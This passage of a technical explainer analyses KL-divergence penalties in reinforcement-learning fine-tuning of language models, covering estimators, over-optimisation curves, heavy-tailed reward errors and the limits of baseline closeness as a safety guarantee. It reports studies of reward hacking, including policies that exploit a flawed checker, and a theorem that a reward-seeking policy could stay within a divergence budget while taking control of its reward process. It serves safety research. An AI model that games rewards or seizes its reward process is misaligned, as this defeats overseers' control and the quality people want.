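Tang and Munos tested how much these errors matter in practice. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, so the penalty served only to restrain reward-seeking. The correct token-level gradient and k3 in the loss reached similar rewards at a given divergence. Tang and Munos suggest this was because the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two orders to be nearly equal.

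In their other test, the divergence was large from the start. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising KL(small model ‖ large model). The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Gradients that also counted the effect on later tokens reduced it fastest.

### Which training runs stayed stable

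Shah and colleagues compared the four placements in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using a checker to compare each final answer with the known one. Each model wrote five responses per problem, and the researchers tested β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used each batch of responses for only one update, so the samples always came from the current policy.

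| Placement | Correct gradient on average? | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | yes | stable | stable |
| k1 in the loss | no | unstable at two of the four β values | unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | no | partial or complete collapse at every β | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | no | stable | stable |

The Qwen runs that remained stable with k1 in the loss performed about the same as those with no penalty, as expected from k1's zero average gradient. When Shah and colleagues made four updates from each batch, so the later updates used slightly outdated samples, every Qwen run with k1 in the loss collapsed.

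They then compared the two stable placements on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which the training had not covered. They summarise the scores as relative gains of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the gains were:

| Model | Mathematics (in-domain) | Science (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
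| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A relative gain of 6.21% would raise a score of 60% to about 64%. Both models did better with the correct gradient on both science and mathematics questions, but one gained more on science and the other gained more on mathematics. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a correct gradient is especially helpful outside the training domain.

Comparing the two placements at the same β is also a problem, because they restrain the policy by different amounts, as the example with two answers shows. In these experiments a larger β consistently lowered the scores, so some of k3's disadvantage might come from stronger restraint. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and they found little difference. Comparing test scores at equal divergence would be more conclusive.

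Shah and colleagues examined the trained Qwen models to try to explain the difference in scores. KL(reference ‖ policy) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from its gradient, and the policy's outputs were less varied with k1 in the reward. They say neither finding directly explains the difference. They also tried adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for both k1 and k3. With either estimator, this did better than k3 in the loss alone.

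### Training without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025) omits the KL penalty when training models to write long chains of reasoning, which also avoids any error in the penalty's gradient. It argues that training on human preferences should adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to reason at length can end up far away, so the restriction is unnecessary. DAPO also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

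A rule-based reward is an important part of the case for dropping the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in its September 2026 edition, still gives the standard reason for regularisation, which is that the reward signal is at best a proxy, so training is prone to over-optimisation. A checker that compares answers with the correct one is much harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because training no longer requires running a frozen copy of the model alongside the policy.

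Reasoning models move a long way in training, but not all of that movement is necessarily useful. Without a KL penalty, the objective gives the same score to every policy that always answers correctly, including one that switches language halfway through. Something else has to keep the policy readable, such as limits on each update or stopping training early. In practice these can be enough to prevent a wholesale change, as in the DAPO model that the Qwen Pilot Team compared with its base model.

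Other projects have followed DAPO in removing the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, does so and also adopts other parts of the method. Shah and colleagues report that Prime-RL, an open-source training library, appears to have removed its KL loss term entirely. In their own test, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was best at predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs when trained without a penalty.

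By 2026, practitioners had not settled on whether to use a KL penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) presents GRPO with the penalty and DAPO without it as alternative objectives. Shah and colleagues list the settings for a correct penalty in three other training libraries. These are research papers and open-source tools, so they are weak evidence about how the largest AI companies train the models they sell.

Several experiments support keeping the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a reasoning model for an unusually long time and found that the penalty was more reliable than DAPO's other techniques or a higher temperature at keeping the outputs varied. The paper gives k3 as its estimator and subtracts the penalty in the loss. If the software differentiates the k3 formula directly, the benefit came from penalising KL(reference ‖ policy) at each token, although the paper writes KL(policy ‖ reference).

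*APO* (2025) trained a model that reads both images and text, with and without a KL penalty. The model without the penalty learned faster and scored higher on a visual mathematics benchmark for most of the training, but its score later began to fall while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model was consistently better on general benchmarks. The paper attributes the late decline to forgetting, but a longer run or a lower learning rate might have changed the comparison.

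In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the KL penalty, but a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty that weak hardly affects which policy is best, since it still lets the odds of a better answer over a worse one grow by a factor of up to e^10,000. Its benefit must come from how it changes individual updates during training. The paper suggests that the need for a penalty may be specific to this kind of task.

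The penalty can also help when the samples are out of date. Large training runs often generate responses while updating the weights, so the responses come from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues simulated this with a delay of up to ten updates and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was again unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward.

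The disagreement over whether to keep the KL penalty is partly about the length and conditions of training. A short run with a reliable checker and fresh samples can do well without a penalty, while the evidence for keeping one comes mostly from long runs, outdated samples and tasks where training had already proved fragile. Few of these experiments vary one condition at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

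### Moving the reference model

*Scaling Up RL* reports that in long runs with a fixed reference model, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changes. Its solution is to reset the reference policy during training and continue from the new baseline. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

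Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty. Suppose that training on the two answers reaches the best policy at β = 1, the developer makes that policy the new reference model, and training starts again. Each round multiplies the odds of B by 2.72. After ten rounds the odds have grown by a factor of 22,026, and B has a probability of 0.9996. A single round at β = 0.1 would have produced the same policy. If every round reaches its optimum, K rounds at a given β are equivalent to one round at β/K.

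The divergences recorded during training understate how far the policy ends up from the original model. No round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its current reference model, and the divergences from all ten rounds add up to 0.44 nats, but the final policy is 2.30 nats from the original.

The divergences of many small steps can add up to far less than the total divergence from the start, because KL divergence can grow with the square of a change. Shifting the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 by v produces a divergence of v²/2 nats. After K equal shifts in the same direction, the centre has moved by Kv, so the divergence from the start is K²v²/2, while the separate steps add up to only Kv²/2. With v = 0.1, each step has a divergence of 0.005 nats, so 100 steps add up to 0.5 nats, but the final divergence from the start is 50 nats.

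The same rule holds approximately for language models while the total change is small, as with steering vectors. For steps in unrelated directions, the divergence from the start is only about the sum of the individual steps' divergences. A developer therefore can't tell from the step sizes alone whether 100 small updates have moved the policy by 0.5 nats or by 50.

Clipping, which GRPO and DAPO both use, has a similar limitation. It compares the policy with the recent version that generated the current batch. With the settings that *BFS-PO* takes from DAPO, the training objective gives no further reward for raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its value in that version. Ten successive batches could still raise the probability by a factor of almost 12. Measuring the total change requires comparing the policy with the original model, because clipping and frequent resets only limit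 how quickly the policy changes.

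## How much reward can a model gain within a given divergence?

Developers who limit a policy's divergence from its reference model need to know how much reward the policy can still gain and whether that gain is a real improvement. Both depend heavily on how often the reference model produces responses with extremely high rewards. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to work out because it involves no training.

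### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the software returns the one with the highest score. The returned responses follow a distribution of their own, the best-of-n policy. Papers usually give its divergence as

KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16. To derive the formula, replace each response's reward with its rank u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. If there are no ties and every single response is very improbable, the rank of one response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1)·log u. Under the best-of-n policy log u averages −1/n, and the formula follows.

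The divergence grows slowly with the number of samples, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. The divergence in the opposite order, KL(reference ‖ best-of-n), is n − 1 − log n, or 12.2 nats at n = 16. It is much larger because the best-of-n policy rarely returns the low-scoring responses that the reference model often writes.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n sampling is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the worse answer only if all 16 samples are the worse one, a 1 in 65,536 chance. The true divergence is then just below log 2, or about 0.693 nats, and cannot exceed log 2 for any n. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases.

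If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16 this bound is 480δ, which is negligible when the most likely response has a probability of one in a million but too large to be useful when it has a probability of 1%. The formula is therefore reliable for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. For these answers, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the reference probability of the returned response. With the two answers above, it gives 0.693 nats at n = 16.

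The optimum of the penalised objective earns the most reward possible for its divergence, and best-of-n sampling can come close to it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that best-of-n sampling and the optimum give identical distributions if the reward is a constant minus an exponentially distributed amount. They also prove that, in a simplified model where the reward adds up along the text, the divergence per token between the two distributions tends to zero as outputs get longer. But this requires n to grow exponentially with length. At a divergence from the baseline of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response would take about 22,000 samples.

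A variant of best-of-n sampling called Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that, under its assumptions, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum's.

### The square-root bound

The penalised objective also leads to a limit on what any policy can gain, however the developer trains it. With r for the reward, π for the policy and ρ for the reference model, the objective is at most β · log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Moving the penalty to the other side gives

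E_π[r] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ ρ) + β · log E_ρ[ exp(r/β) ]

for every positive β. The last term is large if the reference model sometimes produces responses with very high rewards. To control it, suppose that the rewards under the reference model have mean μ and sub-Gaussian tails, meaning roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is

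E_ρ[ exp(t(r − μ)) ] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t

Setting t = 1/β, the gain in average reward satisfies

E_π[r] − μ ≤ β · KL(π ‖ ρ) + σ²/(2β)

Since this holds for every β, we can choose the one that makes the right side smallest, which is σ/√(2·KL). The result is

gain ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π ‖ ρ))

A policy can therefore gain at most one standard deviation of the reference model's rewards at 0.5 nats, two at 2 nats, and four at 8 nats. If the rewards are normally distributed, the policy that maximises the penalised objective reaches this bound exactly. Under the same assumption, best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations at a divergence of 1.84 nats, where the bound is 1.92.

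Mroueh (2024) derives the same bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* and points out that no training algorithm can beat it, because it depends only on the rewards of the reference model's responses. A reward with upper and lower limits always meets the condition, with σ at most half the range. Most learned reward models have no built-in limits, so the condition is an assumption about their scores. If the tails of the reward distribution shrink only exponentially, the gain can grow in proportion to the divergence itself.

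The bound applies separately to the proxy reward and to true quality, meaning the quality people want. At 8 nats, a policy can gain four standard deviations of proxy reward while its true quality stays the same or falls. If true quality is also sub-Gaussian under the reference model, it can fall by at most √(2σ²·KL), where σ now measures the spread of true quality, because the bound also applies to its negative. At 8 nats, this limit is four standard deviations.

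### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as the proxy reward rises. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality and called it the "gold" reward.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train and validate proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

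The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(policy ‖ reference), these curves fitted the results:

- **Best-of-n:** gold gain = d · (a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold gain = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. On the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

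Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then successfully predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve cannot hold at very small divergences, because its slope in d becomes infinite at zero, while the square-root bound limits the slope to √2·σ for light-tailed rewards.

Larger proxies made the fall in gold reward less steep. Proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence.

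Random errors in the proxy can explain why the gold reward rises less than the proxy reward, but not why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 above average in gold reward, so selecting harder on the proxy still raises the gold reward, at half the rate. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

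"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used no KL penalty in most of its reinforcement learning runs. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward at the same divergence. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would. The paper warns that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings.

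*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) later found that training on an ordinary proxy produced a much better policy with a KL penalty than without one. The two results are compatible, because even if the penalty only works like early stopping, a run with it will do much better than a run that continues far past the peak.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the peak and to pass it. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the reference model, and its divergence grows with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the last one produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

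Some of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward, since a change in wording adds to the divergence even if it leaves both rewards the same. A targeted change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

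These experiments used 2022 models, one set of prompts and a gold reward that was itself a model. They measured how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not the additional error that real labellers introduce when their labels depart from what people want.

### Later tests, and the amount of preference data

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model, as in direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rate, with GPT-4 judging which response was better. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of the divergence. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

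*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer form of best-of-n that chooses among the samples at random, favouring those with higher scores. If the proxy is accurate, ordinary best-of-n is preferable because it moves further from the reference model. If the proxy has errors, favouring high scores more strongly raises the possible gain but also the damage from those errors, so an intermediate strength is best.

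Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain grows like

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K the limit on KL(policy ‖ reference). The K part is the square-root bound. For the M part, they assume that responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do is pick the highest of those 2M, and the expected maximum of 2M normal rewards grows only like √(log M).

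Under this theory, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%, if every response in the data is relevant to every prompt.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n with the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

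The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it hardly settles the exact formula. In the same test, log M explained 99.0%. It fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did when the labels included realistic noise, which changed a third of them. √(log M) was significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

The theory also explains a ceiling on the gold reward, but not the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Its ideal proxy gives each response the average gold reward implied by the data, and optimising it never lowers the expected gold reward. A fall requires a proxy that is overconfident about responses it has little data on. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies in their tests, and they propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

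### When a rare response has an enormous reward

The square-root bound fails if extreme rewards are too common under the reference model. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is t⁻² for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and one response in a trillion has a reward above one million.

Now change the policy so that it produces those responses with probability 0.001, and leave everything else in its old proportions. Each of them adds at least a million, so the average reward rises by at least about 1,000. The divergence is

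0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log 0.999 ≈ 0.020 nats

apart from a negligible correction. With light-tailed rewards, the same 0.02 nats could add at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

Choosing even rarer responses makes the gain cheaper still:

| Reward threshold | Reference probability above it | New probability above it | KL(policy ‖ reference) | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
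| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 0.02 nats | at least about 1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 nats | at least about 1,000 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000003 nats | at least about 1,000 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can gain any amount of average reward with arbitrarily small divergence if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. To gain c, the policy must put a probability of about c/t on rewards above a threshold t. The divergence is then roughly c/t times −log of the reference probability above t. With a tail of t⁻², that logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. With an exponential tail of e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the divergence stays near c nats. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like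 t², so the divergence increases with the threshold.

The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the proxy reward is true quality plus an error, and only the error has a heavy tail, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward at almost no divergence. Because true quality is light-tailed, the square-root bound keeps the policy's average quality close to the reference model's. A KL penalty of any weight β fails here because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

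Light tails alone do not guarantee that true quality will rise. Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit as β approaches zero if quality and error are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. For example, a proxy that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the response, and true quality can then fall in the way Gao and colleagues measured.

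Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

Samples of this size cannot reveal one-in-a-trillion events, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own responses. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of the catastrophic case, in which a small divergence yields an enormous reward, but the search does not prove that no such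 reward exists.

Whether future rewards will have light tails is disputed. Kwa and colleagues argue that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so new sources of reward could introduce them. A reward based on an agent's trading profits might have heavy tails, for example. But a checker that returns only 0 or 1 cannot produce them, and a developer can clip any other reward. If the rewards above were clipped at 100, a policy could gain at most about 10 from 0.02 nats of divergence.

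Training may also fail to find the dangerous policies. Reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the policy has sampled, and the policy would rarely sample a response with a probability of one in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They consider the catastrophic outcome more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, because making rare errors more extreme then raises the reward without increasing the divergence.

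Two years later, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still described common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. The researchers had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for their main experiments. Heavy-tailed error is a proven weakness of KL divergence, but there is little evidence so far that it affects the reward models now in use.

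### Penalising large probability ratios

In the case above, the policy makes some responses a billion times as likely as before. KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that ratio, about 20.7, and multiplies it by 0.001. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(P ‖ Q) = E_P[ P(y)/Q(y) ] − 1

The same policy has a χ² divergence of about one million. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely as it is under the baseline. Its KL divergence is far higher, at 1.84 nats, but its χ² divergence is at most 7.3. With the t⁻² tail, best-of-16 raises the average reward only from 2 to about 7.

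The χ² divergence limits the gain under a much weaker assumption, that the reward has finite variance under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is at most σ·√χ², where σ is the ordinary standard deviation of the reward under that model. A reward with the t⁻² tail narrowly fails this condition, so no fixed limit on χ² strictly caps its gain. But all three policies in the table above have a χ² divergence of about one million, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the divergence needed to achieve the gain.

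*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) presents χPO, a training method based on this idea. χPO changes one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing the log of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its log, and clips extreme values. The change penalises χ² and KL divergence together. For rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the combined penalty limits this factor to the order of 1 + R/β.

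In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million response has a reward 1 higher than every other. With a KL penalty, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raised its probability from about 2% to 99.8%. With the combined penalty, the same change raises it only from about 9 in a million to 18 in a million, so if the high reward is a mistake, the model will still rarely give that response.

If the reward is right, however, the policy misses a real improvement. In the earlier example with two answers, the better answer starts with a probability of 0.1. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum raises that probability to 0.9996, while the combined penalty raises it only to 0.72.

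The main evidence for χPO is a proof that the amount of preference data it needs to do nearly as well as a comparison policy depends on how well the reference model's responses cover that one policy. The known guarantees for direct preference optimisation depend on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, and the amount of data grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods experimentally on a summarisation task.

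Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²) at order 2 and approaches KL divergence at order 1. They prove that for any order above 1, a fixed divergence budget caps the gain in reward even for tails such as exp(−√t), which are heavy enough that a KL penalty fails to cap it. The theorem does not cover heavier tails, such as the power law t⁻². In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, they report that higher-order penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

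Another option is to change the reward model instead of the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains a reward model to give low estimates where it has little evidence. With this reward model, the policy did better when trained without a KL penalty than with one, the reverse of the result for an ordinary proxy.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL divergence is still the most popular regulariser in training on human preferences as of 2026, and other methods have often disappeared by the next generation of models.

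## Does staying close to the baseline keep behaviour acceptable?

If the baseline gives an output zero probability, every policy with a finite KL(policy ‖ baseline) also gives it zero probability. Ordinary language models give every token some probability, so in practice the guarantee is weaker: a policy can make a rare output common only if its KL divergence from the baseline is large enough.

Sort all responses into those that show some bad behaviour and those that don't. Grouping outcomes never increases the divergence, so if the behaviour has probability q under the baseline and p under the policy,

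KL(policy ‖ baseline) ≥ p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table gives this minimum in nats.

| Probability under the baseline | To reach 1% | To reach 50% | To reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.014 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 | 13.1 | 27.6 |

If the baseline model produces a behaviour once in a million responses, making it produce that behaviour almost every time takes almost 14 nats of divergence, but making it do so once in a hundred responses can take less than a tenth of a nat. A limit of a few nats therefore helps prevent constant misbehaviour but does little to prevent occasional misbehaviour, which matters if a single instance would be a disaster.

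Pinsker's inequality also limits how much the rate of unsafe responses can change, but only for prompts on which the divergence was measured. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, with safety instructions in the prompt during training but not during testing. In the reinforcement learning run, the logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. They point out that this doesn't bound the change in the unsafe rate without the instructions, because the penalty was computed with them. Even with the instructions, 0.0019 nats per token comes to 1.5 nats over a typical response of 790 tokens, which allows a change of up to 87 percentage points under Pinsker's inequality.

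Limiting how far a model's outputs diverge from the baseline also does not limit the consequences of those outputs. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, warns that its divergence bounds do not guarantee anything about collisions or force. Such guarantees would need further assumptions about the robot's controller and surroundings.

The penalty also preserves any faults in the baseline. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which a checker accepts both honest solutions and ones that exploit a flaw in the checker. In one setting, training reduced the share of exploits below that of the base model. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had pulled the policy back towards the base model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would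 otherwise reach.

### When the baseline imitates the people one trusts

Developers want to keep a policy close to the behaviour of people they trust, but they can measure its divergence only from a model that imitates those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to the imitating model and still be very far from the behaviour of the people themselves.

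Their simplest argument uses two coins. The trusted coin never lands heads, and the coin imitating it lands heads 0.5% of the time, so KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, yet KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite because the policy sometimes produces heads and the trusted coin never does. Two small divergences therefore don't bound the third, which is an extreme failure of the triangle inequality. If heads stands for a harmful action that earns a high reward, a policy can also raise its probability from 0.5% to 50% with a divergence of about 2 nats from the imitator.

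The order of the distributions causes the problem. Training a model on human text minimises KL(people ‖ model), which hardly penalises the model for giving a little probability to things people never do.

### New situations and simple behaviour

The main theorem concerns situations that the imitator's training data do not cover. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a waiter recommends tea half the time, and an imitator's data cover years of his recommendations but no customer in a hat. The imitator combines two hypotheses:

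- **Probability 99.9%:** the waiter treats customers in hats like everyone else.
- **Probability 0.1%:** from the first hat onwards, he recommends only tea.

The two hypotheses make the same predictions for every customer so far, so a million more customers without hats would leave the 0.1% unchanged. When a customer in a hat arrives, a policy begins to recommend only tea.

| Recommendations since the hat | KL(policy ‖ imitator) | KL(policy ‖ waiter) |
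|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 nats | 0.7 nats |
| 5 | 3.4 nats | 3.5 nats |
| 10 | 6.2 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 20 | 6.9 nats | 13.9 nats |
| 100 | 6.9 nats | 69.3 nats |

Each "tea" is evidence for the second hypothesis, so the imitator soon predicts tea with near certainty, and each further "tea" adds almost nothing to the total divergence from the imitator. That total never exceeds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but the divergence from the real waiter, who would have carried on as usual, keeps growing.

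Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of learning that combines all computable ways of predicting a sequence. Each way is a program, and every extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. The proof has five steps:

1. Pick an event that has never happened and is easy to describe.
2. For every program that predicts the trusted people, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards chooses actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
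3. The extra code describes the event, the reward, a target for the reward and a search for actions that reach it. If this takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. The event has not happened yet, so both programs fit the data equally well, and learning leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged.
5. After the event, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, or 0.69 · Δ nats.

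With 100 bits of extra code, that is 69 nats in total, whether the policy then takes a hundred actions or a billion. (The published theorem has a looser constant.) The policy can also copy the imitator until the event without adding any KL divergence, which leaves its whole KL budget for afterwards.

More training data barely helps. A larger dataset includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event still missing from it takes slightly longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a round-numbered time step is a new event with a short description.

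The theorem shows that high reward can be achieved with little divergence from the baseline, but not that high reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues base the claim of harm on earlier arguments that a capable agent could secure maximal reward permanently only by taking control of the process that rewards it. Anyone who rejects those arguments can accept the theorem without being alarmed by it.

It is also unclear how much the theorem implies for real models. A lifetime limit of ten nats is about 14 bits, or roughly two characters of code, so the proof does not show that a reward-seeking policy would fit within it. But developers usually penalise the divergence of each response separately, and the total over thousands of responses can be far larger. The theorem may also not carry over to real models because the short program in step 2 could take astronomically long to run its search. A real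 language model does a limited amount of computation per token and may give no weight to behaviour it cannot compute.

### Why total variation distance does worse

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which they show can fail even when the baseline is the trusted policy itself. Moving 1% of the probability to a different action changes the total variation distance by at most 0.01, however unlikely that action was before. A policy that maximises reward within a limit on this distance therefore moves as much probability as it can to the actions with the highest expected reward. Their second theorem is that no other actions become more likely.

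If the reward is faulty and the best-scoring action is a catastrophe that the trusted people would never cause, the policy causes it 1% of the time. Any finite limit on KL(policy ‖ trusted) would have ruled it out. The two measures differ much less for an action with a baseline probability of one in a million, since a policy can take that action 1% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats.

### The teacher who said nothing

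To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of the open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and served as the baseline for the teacher's. After each reply from the student, a small sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

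They first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a good weight. Either the policy found a strategy with a reward high enough to make the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never learned anything. They therefore built a hard limit into the policy. At each token, one output of the network sets what share of the remaining KL budget to use, and the software mixes the policy's distribution with Mixtral's to match that share. The budget per episode rose from zero to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training.

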